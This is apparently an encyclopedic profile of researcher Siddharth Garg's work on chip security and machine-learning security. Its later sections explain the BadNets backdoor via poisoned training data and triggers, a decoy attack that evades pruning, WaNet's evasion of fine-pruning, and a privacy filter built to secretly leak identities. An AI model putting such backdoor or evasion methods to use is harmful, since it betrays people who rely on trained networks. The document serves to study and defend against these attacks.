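# Siddharth Garg: a career from hardware security to machine learning security

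## Who is Siddharth Garg, and what posts has he held?

Siddharth Garg is an electrical and computer engineer who works on the security of computer hardware and of machine learning. He is a professor at NYU Tandon, the engineering school of New York University (NYU), and a member of the NYU Center for Cybersecurity (CCS). Hardware researchers know him for his work on split manufacturing, in which different foundries (factories that make chips to other companies' designs) make parts of one chip, so that an untrusted foundry never sees the whole design. Machine learning researchers are more likely to know BadNets, a 2017 paper he co-wrote. It showed that whoever trains a neural network can hide a backdoor in it, meaning behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

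### Training and posts

Garg earned a B.Tech. in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras in 2004 and an M.S. in the same subject at Stanford in 2005. He then went to Carnegie Mellon University, where Diana Marculescu supervised his Ph.D. in electrical and computer engineering. He finished the Ph.D. in 2009 and stayed on as a postdoctoral fellow from October 2009 to August 2010, according to his NYU Tandon faculty profile, *Siddharth Garg*.

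He was an assistant professor at the University of Waterloo in Ontario from September 2010 to August 2014. He won his first prize for security research in 2013, so he had already changed fields before he joined NYU as an assistant professor in fall 2014. He became an Institute Associate Professor there in 2020.

NYU made Garg a full Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering in fall 2025, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Siddharth Garg*, and NYU Tandon's *Tandon Directory* also lists him as Professor. His Tandon profile still gave his older title in June 2026, most likely because nobody had updated it.

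At NYU, Garg leads a research group called EnSuRe and belongs to NYU WIRELESS, a research centre that funds part of his work. *Siddharth Garg*, his biography on the group's site, lists his teaching as computer architecture, chip design and an advanced graduate class on the security of machine learning.

### The doctoral thesis: why chips of one design differ

Garg's 2009 thesis was about how to model and reduce the system-level effects of process variation in digital chips. Process variation is the difference between the transistors a designer specifies and the ones a foundry makes. Transistors are so small that no foundry can control their dimensions exactly, so copies of the same chip differ. The problem gets worse as transistors shrink.

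Garg and Marculescu (2013), in *Addressing Process Variations at the Microarchitecture and System Level*, a survey of the field, set out the standard model. Take the gate length of a transistor, which is typically the smallest feature that the foundry can print. For transistor *i* on a die (the piece of silicon that becomes one chip), the length is

*L*ᵢ = *L*₀ + *D* + *W*ᵢ

Here *L*₀ is the length the designer asked for, *D* is an error that is the same for every transistor on a die but varies from die to die, and *W*ᵢ is an error specific to each transistor. Both errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the foundry tells the designer how wide the curves are. Neighbouring transistors also tend to have errors in the same direction, and in one common model this correlation falls exponentially with the distance between them.

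These errors affect speed and power very differently. A logic gate's delay changes roughly in proportion to the error, so a 30% spread in gate length produces a spread of about 30% in delay. The slowest signal path, called the "critical path", limits the chip's top speed. Leakage, the power a gate wastes while idle, depends exponentially on gate length, so a small error in length can change leakage a lot. Two copies of the same design may therefore differ somewhat in top speed and a great deal in wasted power, and measurements on an industrial test chip showed this pattern.

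A designer can plan for the worst case, which makes every chip slower and increases its power use, or ignore the variation and discard the chips that miss their targets. Statistical design instead treats the variation as a set of random variables and maximises the yield, the share of chips that meet the targets for speed and power.

Engineers already did this for individual transistors and gates. Working at "system level" means treating the chip as a modest number of modules, such as processor cores and memories, instead of millions of transistors. The designer needs a compact model of each module that turns the foundry's error figures into a distribution of speeds and power draws. The designer combines those distributions to make a prediction for the whole chip, and can use it to decide, for instance, which modules to include or how to divide the chip into regions, each with its own voltage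 and clock.

In *3D-GCP*, Garg and Marculescu applied this approach to three-dimensional chips, which stack several dies. They showed that, for the same number of critical paths, a stacked design is always less likely than a flat one to reach a given clock frequency. As a simplified example, suppose that only the shared error *D* matters and that nine dies in ten are fast enough. A flat chip then passes 90% of the time, while a stack of two independent dies passes 81% of the time because both dies must be fast.

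In a companion paper, Garg and Marculescu (2009) checked a model of this kind against detailed circuit simulation and found an error of at most 0.7% in the average delay of the slowest path. They also proposed a way of assembling stacks that accounts for the variation and maximizes the chance that the finished system meets its targets.

Garg's thesis and his later security papers both consider how a designer should reason about a chip that differs from its design, whether because the foundry is imprecise, as in the thesis, or because it may be dishonest, as in the security papers. Manufacturing variation also matters for detecting tampering. If untampered copies of one design already differ in speed and leakage, an odd measurement is weak evidence that somebody tampered with a chip. The idea that these connections led Garg to change fields is an inference, not his own account.

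### Honours

| Year | Honour | Work concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Best Paper Award, International Symposium on Quality in Electronic Design (ISQED) | Process variation; probably *3D-GCP* |
| 2010 | Angel G. Jordan Award, Carnegie Mellon | Thesis contributions and service to the community |
| 2010 | Paper award, Semiconductor Research Corporation TECHCON | A conference paper |
| 2013 | Best Student Paper Award, USENIX Security Symposium | Split manufacturing |
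| 2015 | CAREER Award, National Science Foundation (NSF) | Design software for chips that outside foundries make |
| 2016 | Distinguished Student Paper Award, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Chips that prove their answers correct to a weaker, trusted chip |
| 2016 | "Brilliant 10", *Popular Science* | Split manufacturing |
| 2019 | Top Picks in Hardware Security | A 2015 paper on camouflaging, the use of logic gates that look alike under a microscope |
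| 2024 | Best Paper Award, *ACM Transactions on Design Automation of Electronic Systems* (TODAES) | VeriGen, a language model that writes chip designs |

The ISQED entry includes "probably" because the paper was identified by venue and year. *3D-GCP* is the paper from that year's symposium that Garg and Marculescu cite in their survey. The 2013 and 2016 prizes were for student papers, so Garg shares the credit with students. Garg calls both "best paper awards", but NYU Tandon's list is more exact.

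Garg's CAREER Award, a grant for promising young faculty, was worth $500,000 over five years, according to NYU Tandon's *National Science Foundation Award Will Secure Microchip Design and Manufacturing*. He dates the award to 2015, but the project ran from June 2016 to May 2021, according to the public grant record, which CPS-VO lists under the full title *Re-thinking Electronic Design Automation Algorithms for Secure Outsourced Integrated Circuit Fabrication*. Electronic design automation is the software engineers use to lay out chips, ordinarily with goals like speed, power and cost. Garg proposed to rework its algorithms so that a designer could use an offshore foundry without having to trust it not to steal the design or insert a hardware Trojan, a malicious change that stays dormant until a chosen condition occurs.

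The magazine prize recognised related work. Popular Science's *The Man Who Defends Hardware From Hackers* (2016) credited Garg with using mathematics to decide which parts of a chip should go to which manufacturer, where others had divided chips at random. It also said, without naming a source, that Boeing and other large companies were using the method.

### The Center for Cybersecurity and two colleagues

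CCS is a research and teaching centre that spans NYU's schools. The NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Profile Category* lists faculty including computer scientists from the Courant Institute, electrical engineers from Tandon and researchers from NYU Abu Dhabi. The centre also holds CSAW, an annual student-run cybersecurity event. In the centre's newsletter, *CyberByte* (2026), Alon Hillel-Tuch of Tandon describes the event as part of a wider effort to prepare students to build solutions, publish research and enter the profession.

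Garg is a professor in the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering and a member of the NYU Center for Cybersecurity (CCS). In practice, membership seems to mean joint projects with people from other departments. One example, featured in the center's *CyberByte* (2024), is a study of two online communities that made deepfakes, or convincing fake images and videos of real people. Rachel Greenstadt, a computer scientist at Tandon, led the study, and Garg co-authored it. The team found that the communities' members talked mostly about technique and often professed ethical aims, but mainly made or requested pornography of people who had not consented.

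Ramesh Karri is the colleague closest to Garg's hardware work. He studies trustworthy hardware, which means designing and testing chips so that their owners can rely on them. He has taught at Tandon and its predecessor, the Polytechnic Institute, since 1998 and now chairs Garg's department. According to NYU Tandon's *Ramesh Karri*, he co-founded CCS in 2009 and co-directed it from 2016 to 2024. He also founded the Embedded Systems Challenge, a yearly contest in which teams attack and defend hardware.

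Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, Garg's co-author on BadNets, comes from software security. According to NYU Tandon's page *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, his research looks for ways to automate the understanding of large programs to uncover hidden behaviour and undocumented assumptions. That background suits the study of backdoors. Dolan-Gavitt received his Ph.D. from Georgia Tech in 2014 and joined NYU in 2015.

He now works at XBOW, a company that builds AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in web applications before attackers can exploit them. It is less clear whether he still has a post at NYU. Smashing Security's *Brendan Dolan-Gavitt*, a podcast guest biography, calls him a Distinguished Engineer at XBOW and describes his ten years at Tandon as past. Another version from Smashing Security says he is on leave from the university. The first version seems to be the later one, since ten years from 2015 runs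 to 2025.

According to the bibliography dblp, the three men also published together in 2024, on a set of problems for testing how well language models can break into computer systems.

### How a chip passes from designer to foundry

Many companies that sell chips own no factory. Their engineers describe what the circuit should do in a language such as Verilog, which looks like ordinary program code. Software translates the description into logic gates, the small circuits that carry out elementary operations. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires between them. The result is a layout, a file with the exact shapes of every layer of the chip.

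The designer sends this file to the foundry, which uses it to make a set of masks. In a step called lithography, the foundry shines light through the mask, which works like a stencil, to print its pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon with room for many copies of the chip. The foundry builds the transistors first, then adds layers of metal wiring above them. The wafer is then cut into dies, and each die gets a protective package, often at another company.

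The foundry needs the complete layout to make the chip, so a dishonest employee there has everything needed to copy the design or to change a few gates among millions. The designer can test the sealed parts that come back, but a hardware Trojan does nothing until its condition occurs, and the tests may never produce that condition. Jason Blocklove, a doctoral candidate in the department that Karri chairs, told NYU Tandon that the only way to fix a manufactured chip is to replace it.

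### How a neural network learns from examples

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable settings, called weights. Nobody writes rules into it. To build one that recognises road signs, a developer collects photographs, labels each with the right answer ("stop", "speed limit") and starts with weights set at random.

Training then repeats one cycle. The network takes in a photograph and returns a probability for each kind of sign. A formula called the loss, *J*, turns the mistake into a number. With a common choice of formula, a network that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 has a loss of about 1.6, and one that gives it 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The training program works out, for every weight *w*, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

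*w* ← *w* − *η* × ∂*J*/∂*w*

The developer picks a small number for the step size *η*. After many passes through the photographs, the network gets most of them right, and usually most new photographs of the same sort too.

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, so developers often start with a network that someone else has trained and adjust it with a smaller set of examples. This is called transfer learning, and Garg and his colleagues made VeriGen in much this way, from a general model for writing code. A developer who reuses a network also reuses its weights, and it is very hard to tell from those millions of numbers what the network will do.

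The usual way to test a neural network is to hold some labelled examples back from training and count how many the finished network gets right. A high score is good evidence about inputs that resemble those examples, but very little evidence about an input nobody thought to include, such as a stop sign with a particular sticker on it.

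## What did he contribute to the security of computer chips?

Most of Garg's work on chip security is about how a company can use a foundry it does not trust. He has worked on hiding part of the design from the foundry and on checking the finished chip's outputs. He also helped break a well-known defence against people who buy a chip to copy it.

### The untrusted foundry

In *Ensuring Chip Integrity*, a 2016 interview with IEEE, the engineers' professional association, Garg described the dangers chip designers face. Somebody at the foundry can insert a hardware Trojan. The foundry can make extra copies and sell them on the black market, or sell faulty chips under the designer's name. A competitor can buy the finished chip, strip it layer by layer and reconstruct the blueprint.

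A Trojan is extremely difficult to patch, and it weakens the software running on the chip. Garg gave the example of a tiny change to a processor's blueprint that other researchers had demonstrated. After a certain sequence of instructions, the altered chip gave an ordinary program administrator privileges. A Trojan in an encryption chip could leak the secret keys.

Some Trojans use a timer to stay inactive until the factory's tests are over. One known defence is to cut the chip's power regularly, which resets the timer. In *An Attack and a Defence in the Context of Hardware Security*, a University of Waterloo thesis, Imeson (2013) designed a timer with a random element that uses less circuitry and has to hold its count for a much shorter time, so power cuts are less effective against it. The attacker still has surprisingly fine control over when the Trojan activates.

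*Verifiable ASICs* (2016), which Garg co-wrote with Wahby, Howald and others, explains that other checks also have weaknesses. Measurements of speed and power can miss a Trojan, because researchers have built some whose effects fall within normal process variation. Engineers can instead take sample chips apart and inspect them under a microscope, but this is expensive for a chip with billions of transistors. It also would not reveal one known Trojan, which changes only the chemical treatment of a few transistors.

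Only five countries had top-end foundries in 2016, which limited the obvious solution of using only a trusted foundry. India's own technology was 25 years behind, and about 100 million times worse as measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

### Split manufacturing

Garg's first defense against untrusted foundries dates from his years at Waterloo. In the 2013 paper *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing*, he and colleagues including Imeson and Emtenan proposed building a chip in two tiers. The untrusted foundry makes the tier with the logic gates and most of the wires. The designer "lifts" the remaining wires to another tier, which a trusted manufacturer makes separately, and the two are then joined. Others had suggested that stacked chips might help against Trojans, but Garg and his colleagues knew of no earlier work on how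 to use them effectively.

Hiding wires helps because a useful Trojan has to attach to a particular gate, such as the one that controls a program's privileges. NAND gates all look alike, so a saboteur tells them apart by their connections.

The paper's measure of this protection is called k-security. A gate is k-secure if the foundry cannot distinguish it from at least *k* − 1 other gates, even with information about what the circuit is meant to be. A saboteur who picks one of the *k* candidates blindly therefore hits the target with probability

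*P* = 1/*k*

With *k* = 8, that is 12.5%. Altering all eight would certainly include the target, but would give the designer eight changes to detect instead of one.

Suppose a small circuit has two inverters (gates that turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0), one feeding an AND gate and the other an OR gate. If the foundry sees every wire, it can tell the inverters apart. If the designer lifts the two wires that leave the inverters, they look identical to the foundry, and each is 2-secure. The foundry can still identify the AND gate, however many wires are lifted, because it is the only one on the chip. To prevent that, the designer would have to add a decoy or build the circuit from fewer types of gate.

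Choosing the wires is a hard computational problem, and Imeson and his co-authors proposed a practical method for it. Imeson also compared the idea with k-anonymity, a data privacy rule requiring each person in a published table to look the same as at least *k* − 1 others, and found similarities and important differences.

A lifted wire has to travel up to the other tier and back, which takes space and can slow the signal. Imeson and colleagues tested their method on benchmark circuits, the standard examples that researchers use for comparison, and presented the result as a trade-off between security and cost. Popular Science described the method more favorably, writing that it gave far greater security "without spiking the cost of production". The magazine's statement that Boeing was already using the method also needs some caution, because in his IEEE interview that October, Garg described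 split manufacturing as one of several approaches he was looking at and mentioned no commercial user.

### Breaking a camouflage scheme

Split manufacturing is meant to protect a chip's design from the foundry, but a competitor who buys the finished chip gets both tiers and can take them apart. Camouflaging is a defence against that competitor. The designer uses gates with dummy electrical contacts, so that NAND, NOR and XOR gates look the same under a microscope but still perform their different functions when the chip runs.

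Camouflaged gates are bigger and slower than normal ones and use more power, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques*, so a designer can include only a few. In 2013 Rajendran, Sam, Sinanoglu and Karri (soon to be Garg's colleague) proposed camouflaging gates that interfere with one another, so that an attacker cannot work out one without knowing the rest. They argued that the attacker would then have to try every combination, and that 63 camouflaged gates in a circuit of about 2,400 would take thousands of years to work out.

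The number of combinations does grow very fast. If each gate could be any of three types, 20 gates give

3²⁰ = 3,486,784,401

or about 3.5 billion candidates. With 63 gates there are about 10³⁰.

But an attacker with a working copy of the chip can eliminate many candidates with a single input. For example, a camouflaged gate might be a NAND, NOR or XOR. If both its inputs are 0, a NAND or NOR outputs 1 and an XOR outputs 0. If the inputs are 0 and 1, a NAND outputs 1 and a NOR outputs 0. These two tests are enough to identify the gate. In a larger circuit, if every input ruled out half of the remaining candidates, 32 inputs would reduce 3.5 billion to one. If the chip has many output pins, an input can rule out more than half, because it returns many bits of information. However, a circuit could be built to reveal very little each time.

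In 2015, El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara, in *Integrated Circuit (IC) Decamouflaging*, turned this into an attack. They call any assignment of types to the camouflaged gates a completion. A candidate completion is one that agrees with the real chip on every input tried so far. A set of inputs is discriminating when it eliminates every incorrect completion. The attack builds such a set as follows:

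1. A SAT solver, a general program for solving logical puzzles, looks for two candidate completions and an input on which their outputs would differ.
2. The attacker applies that input to the working chip. At least one of the two candidates must be wrong, and it drops out along with any others that disagree with the chip.
3. The attacker repeats this until the solver can find no such pair. All the remaining candidates then behave identically, so any of them is a correct copy.

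In the worst case the solver's task is as hard as any in a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. In practice it was easy. The authors camouflaged the same number of gates as the 2013 paper had, chosen in the same way. These were the five larger circuits:

| Circuit | Gates | Camouflaged gates | Estimated time to try every combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| c5315 | 2,406 | 63 | over 10¹³ years |
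| c7552 | 3,512 | 65 | over 10¹⁴ years |
| s5378 | 2,779 | 56 | over 10¹⁰ years |
| s9234 | 5,597 | 79 | over 10²¹ years |
| s38584 | 19,234 | 128 | over 10⁴¹ years |

The attack succeeded on all of them in less than 2,500 seconds, or about 40 minutes (50 in the authors' slides), and never needed more than about 70 inputs. Choosing the gates carefully gave no more protection than choosing them at random. On a small circuit called c432, the attack worked even with all 160 gates camouflaged.

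Real chips have memory, so their output depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one. The 2015 attack relied on setting and reading that memory through the scan chain, a feature built in for factory testing. A reasonable objection was that a designer can block access to the scan chain.

El Massad, Garg and Tripunitara (2017), in *Reverse Engineering Camouflaged Sequential Circuits Without Scan Access*, tried the attack without scan access. They searched for sequences of inputs instead of single inputs, using a model checker, a program that analyzes how a system changes over time. They made ten versions of each of 16 circuits, each with 32 camouflaged gates, and fully solved 135 of the 160. One circuit was part of a processor called VIPER and had more than 5,000 gates. Each of its ten versions took about 4 to 10 hours.

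Blocking the scan chain protected some circuits. The new attack failed on every version of s9234 and on nine of the ten versions of s5378, though it identified 21 to 29 of the 32 gates in each of those nine. Both circuits had been broken in 2015. The software crashed on the largest circuit, s38584, and the authors excluded it from the count. They called their evidence on whether blocking access helps "mixed", which seems fair.

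The defenders accepted that the 2015 attack worked. NYU Abu Dhabi, whose researchers had helped devise the earlier method, lists that method as vulnerable and describes a replacement called CamoPerturb. The designer changes the circuit so that it gives the wrong output for one secret input, then adds a small camouflaged block that corrects the error. The number of possible inputs doubles with every input pin, and an attacker has to find the secret one to copy the chip exactly.

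The weakness of this type of defence is that an inexact copy may be good enough. El Massad and colleagues pointed out that the incorrect completions agree with the correct one on almost all inputs. This matters little for a password checker, which is useless if it gets the single secret input wrong, but a thief copying a video decoder would probably accept one mistake in billions of cases.

### Chips that prove their answers

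Garg's third approach lets the foundry see the whole design, and even change it, but checks every answer the chip gives. It uses verifiable computation, in which a machine returns an answer with a proof that a weaker, trusted machine can check. The chip is an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), which is built for one particular job.

Wahby and colleagues designed a system called Zebra, in which an advanced but untrusted foundry makes a "prover" chip that does the computation and produces the proof. A trusted foundry, probably with much older technology, makes a "verifier" chip that rejects the answer if the proof fails. "I don't have to trust the chip", Garg told NYU Tandon in *Cybersecurity Researchers Design a Chip that Checks for Sabotage*.

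The verifier must do less work than the computation itself, or there would be no point in having a prover. Zebra requires a computation made of additions and multiplications, arranged in *d* layers of *G* operations each. The numbers are remainders after division by a large prime *p*. The verifier begins with the claimed output and asks the prover a random question about the last layer. The answer turns a claim about that layer into a claim about the one before, and so on back to the input, which the verifier already knows. The paper compares this to cross-examination because a prover that gives a false output must make further false claims to support it, and cannot predict which questions will test them.

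For an output of |*y*| numbers, the chance that a wrong answer gets through is less than

*ε* = (log₂|*y*| + 5*d* log₂*G*) / *p*

With 20 layers of 2¹⁴ (16,384) operations, an output of the same width and *p* = 2⁶¹ − 1, this comes to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, less than one in a quadrillion. The bound holds whatever the foundry did to the prover. Ignoring constant factors, direct computation takes about 328,000 operations (*d* × *G*), while the verifier's work grows with *d* × log₂*G*, which is 280, plus the roughly 33,000 numbers in the input and output.

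The prover, however, has to do far more work than the computation alone. In earlier systems the overhead was at least 100,000-fold and usually more than 10 million-fold. Zebra uses a comparatively light type of proof and runs the prover on an untrusted chip from a newer foundry, which is efficient enough to do the extra work. A chip's area shrinks roughly with the square of its smallest feature, and its energy use with the cube, so going from 350 nanometres to 7, a factor of 50, would cut area 2,500-fold and energy 125,000-fold.

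Zebra's two chips together should be compared with a single trusted chip that does the computation directly. The pair does better only when the foundries are more than a decade apart in technology and the computation has tens of thousands of suitable operations. On the number theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform used in signal processing, the pair roughly matched the trusted chip at 1,024 points and was two to three times better at larger sizes. For several hundred parallel operations on Curve25519, a curve used in encryption, it was about twice as good.

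The verifier uses nearly all the energy. In the 1,024-point transform, its calculations took about 2,700 microjoules and the prover's about 10, because every operation on the verifier's old technology uses so much energy.

Zebra has severe limits. Ordinary programs are full of comparisons and fixed-size integers, which do not translate well into the additions and multiplications it uses. Much of a neural network does translate well, and Garg later applied such proofs to neural networks in a system called SafetyNets. A proof also doesn't show whether the prover is leaking data, so whoever assembles the system has to isolate the prover from everything except the verifier. Even where Zebra outperforms a trusted chip, it takes orders of magnitude more resources than running the computation on the untrusted chip without checking the result.

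The verifier also needs fresh secret data for each run, which somebody has to compute in advance. At 10,000 runs a second and 10,000 bytes per run, a 10-terabyte hard drive holds about a day's supply. Zebra's cost figures leave out this preparation, on the assumption that thousands of verifiers could share it.

Some of the same researchers, without Garg, returned to the problem a year later. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) called the daily delivery of hard drives a "preposterous assumption" and introduced a successor, Giraffe, that counts the preparation as a cost. Giraffe breaks even on running costs when a job runs the same calculation on about 30 or more sets of data. The paper still described the absolute cost of verifiability as very high.

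Garg had also acknowledged in his IEEE interview that costs were still high, and said he hoped to make the method practical for commercial chip companies within a few years. The National Science Foundation gave him and four researchers at other universities a five-year grant of $3 million, and he told NYU Tandon that they planned to build prototypes in "real silicon chips". The project's public summary, CPS-VO's *Verifiable Hardware*, also lists fabrication among its aims. There seems to be no public report of a finished chip, and the results for both Zebra and Giraffe come from simulation and cost models.

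## How did he come to study backdoors in neural networks, and what did he find?

By 2017, training a large neural network could take weeks on many processors. Many people therefore rented computing from a cloud company or downloaded a network that somebody else had trained. As a sign of the demand for rented computing, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) reports that the price of one type of Amazon machine hit its ceiling of $144 an hour two days before the deadline of that year's largest machine learning conference.

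These users were in much the same position as chip designers who depend on outside foundries, a problem Garg had studied until then. Dolan-Gavitt told Quartz that the team had seen people outsource more and more training, and "it kind of set off alarm bells for us". Garg co-wrote two papers on outsourced networks that year. SafetyNets covers the case where a cloud runs a network for a client, and BadNets covers the case where a cloud trains one.

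### SafetyNets: checking that the cloud ran the right network

A company that pays a cloud provider to run its neural network has reason to doubt the answers, because the provider could save money by running a smaller, less accurate network, or malware could alter the results. In *SafetyNets*, Ghodsi, Gu and Garg (2017) had the cloud return a proof with its answers. As in Zebra, the company checks the proof by working backwards from the output and asking random questions about each layer.

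The questions follow a procedure called the sum-check protocol. In a small example, the cloud claims that the values of the formula *g*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 3*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁ + 2 add up to 13 over the four cases where each *x* is 0 or 1. The client could check this by adding 2, 2, 3 and 6, but a real network would have far too many cases to add.

1. The cloud adds up over *x*₂ only and sends what is left, *h*(*x*₁) = 5*x*₁ + 4.
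2. The client checks that *h*(0) + *h*(1) = 4 + 9 = 13.
3. The client picks a random number, say 7, and works out *h*(7) = 39. The cloud must now prove that *g*(7, 0) + *g*(7, 1) = 39, a claim with one variable fewer.
4. When no variables are left, the client computes a single value of *g* and compares.

If the cloud had claimed 14, it would have needed a different straight line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so checking a random point would almost certainly either expose the false line or leave the cloud with another false claim to prove.

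Like Zebra, SafetyNets handles only additions and multiplications of whole numbers. That rules out the ReLU, a common operation in neural networks that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. Ghodsi and colleagues squared the numbers instead, and their network still recognized 99.4% of handwritten digits correctly.

For a four-layer speech network, the client could check the proof 8 to 82 times faster than it could run the network, with the largest speedups on large batches. The proof added about 5% to the cloud's running time, and a wrong answer had less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing the check. The overhead was far smaller than Zebra's, although the networks were small and the cloud could still see the client's data.

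The proof shows only that the cloud applied the agreed weights to the client's input. If those weights contain a backdoor, a correct calculation produces the attacker's answer, and the proof is still valid. Ghodsi and colleagues say in a footnote that SafetyNets cannot catch errors that come from the model itself.

### BadNets: when the cloud does the training

In BadNets, the user chooses the network's structure, sends it out for training and gets back the weights. The user then tests the network on labelled examples that the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. None of these examples contains the trigger.

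The backdoor has to fit into the network's existing weights, because the user would notice the change in structure if the attacker added a second network to look for the trigger. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training set. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them false labels and trained on the mixture. Training reduces the loss on false labels just as it does on true ones, so the network learns to do its original task and also to give the false label when the trigger appears.

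They began with handwritten digits. The simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. In one version of the attack, the pixel made the network read each digit as the next one up. The network without a backdoor misread 0.50% of clean digits and the backdoored one 0.48%, so a test on clean data would not have revealed the backdoor. When the pixel was present, the backdoored network gave the attacker's answer more than 99% of the time. The attack worked even when images with the trigger made up only 10% of the training data.

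The road-sign experiment used 8,612 American photographs and three kinds of sign. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. The attacker wanted the network to read a stop sign with a trigger on it as a speed-limit sign.

| Accuracy (%) | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
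| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Marked stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues reported that the backdoors reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1%, which is true of the yellow square but not of the bomb. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A user who set a minimum accuracy for each kind of sign might have rejected these networks.

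A second version of the attack, in which the yellow square triggered a random wrong answer, helps to rule out the possibility that the sticker caused mistakes just by covering part of the sign. The honest network still read 82.0% of the marked signs correctly, while the backdoored one read 1.3% correctly.

The team also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was a single photograph, so it is weak evidence of how often the trick would work on a road.

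The last experiment tested transfer learning. A user downloads the American network, keeps the early layers, which detect shapes, and retrains the rest on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. Some neurons, the network's basic units, responded only to the trigger. Gu and colleagues strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the weights feeding those neurons before the user downloaded the network.

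| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Clean images (%) | Marked images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 20 times | 68.3 | 45.1 |
| Backdoored, strengthened 100 times | 59.4 | 30.8 |

The paper's abstract reports that the trigger cut accuracy by 25%, without mentioning that this figure is for the strengthened attack. It seems to be the difference between 70.2% and 45.1%. Without strengthening, the trigger cut the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 points. Strengthening by a factor of 20 also left the backdoored network 4.4 points less accurate on clean images than the network without a backdoor, which a careful user might notice.

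An attacker still has to get the network to a victim. In the longer 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues examined two popular sources of trained networks. A publisher can list a file's hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. On the Caffe Model Zoo, 20 of 27 model pages listed no hash. One popular model's hash did not match its file, and none of its 25 comments mentioned this. The download code in Keras, a widely used machine learning library, had a bug that skipped the hash check, which the team reported. Hashes and digital signatures protect against tampering on the way to the user, but not against a dishonest original trainer.

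Quartz and the trade publication CIO Dive both covered the 2017 paper and noted that it had not yet been peer reviewed. Quartz introduced it as a way to manipulate the AI that powers self-driving cars, which overstated the result, since the team had tested a sign detector and not a car. CIO Dive drew the broader lesson that whoever trains an AI system can leave a way into it. BadNets was early, but other groups published backdoor attacks at about the same time.

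### Fine-Pruning: trying to remove a backdoor

In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) proposed what they called the first effective defences against backdoors. They started from a finding in *BadNets* that the trigger activates neurons which stay at or near zero on clean images. A defender can therefore run clean images through the network and delete the neurons that stay dormant, starting with the least active and stopping when accuracy on clean images begins to fall.

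The team tried this "pruning" on three attacks. In the first, sunglasses made a face recogniser identify the wearer as somebody else. In the second, a noise pattern made a speech recogniser misidentify spoken digits. The third was the road-sign attack with random wrong answers. When the team allowed accuracy on clean inputs to fall by about 4%, pruning cut the success rate from 99% to 0% for the face attack, from 77% to 13% for the speech attack and from 98% to 35% for the road-sign attack.

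They then worked out how an attacker would respond. The attacker prunes the network first, trains the backdoor into the remaining neurons, and puts the deleted neurons back as decoys, so the defender's pruning removes only the decoys. In the face recogniser, pruning had no effect on this backdoor until accuracy on clean inputs had fallen below 23%.

Another possible defence is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on clean data. It often fails against the ordinary attack, because training changes a weight only if a small change to it would affect the loss. If a neuron outputs zero on every clean image, small changes to its incoming weights don't affect the loss, so those weights stay as the attacker left them.

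Fine-pruning prunes a network first and then fine-tunes it. Pruning removes the dormant neurons that hold the backdoor in an ordinary attack. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into active neurons, fine-tuning changes those neurons' weights.

| Success rate of the attack (%) | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Faces, decoy attack | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
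| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 |
| Speech, decoy attack | 78.0 | 52.0 | 0.0 |
| Road signs, ordinary attack | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 |
| Road signs, decoy attack | 89.9 | 41.9 | 36.6 |

Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 points, and the extra training took minutes. The road-sign results are weaker, partly because any wrong answer there counts as a successful attack.

Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose, and Liu and colleagues could not rule out weights that would keep the backdoor even after training on clean data. The 2019 version of BadNets, whose authors include all three of them, also notes that such defences came with no provable guarantee.

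Later attackers got past the method. In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) replaced the sticker with a slight warping of the whole image, which people hardly notice. As they pruned neurons, clean accuracy was never much higher than the attack's success rate, so no amount of pruning could remove the backdoor and keep the network accurate.

### Privacy filters and private inference

Garg also studied privacy tools from outside suppliers, such as a filter that replaces the face in a photograph with another person's while keeping the expression. Users typically test such a filter by training a second network to guess the original identity. In *Subverting Privacy-Preserving GANs*, Liu, Tan and Garg (2020) built a filter that passes this test but hides the original identity in tiny changes to the output image. The filter's maker could recover the identity every time. The datasets were small, with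 six cartoon-like characters in one and eight people in the other, but another version of the filter stored enough information to reconstruct the whole original picture.

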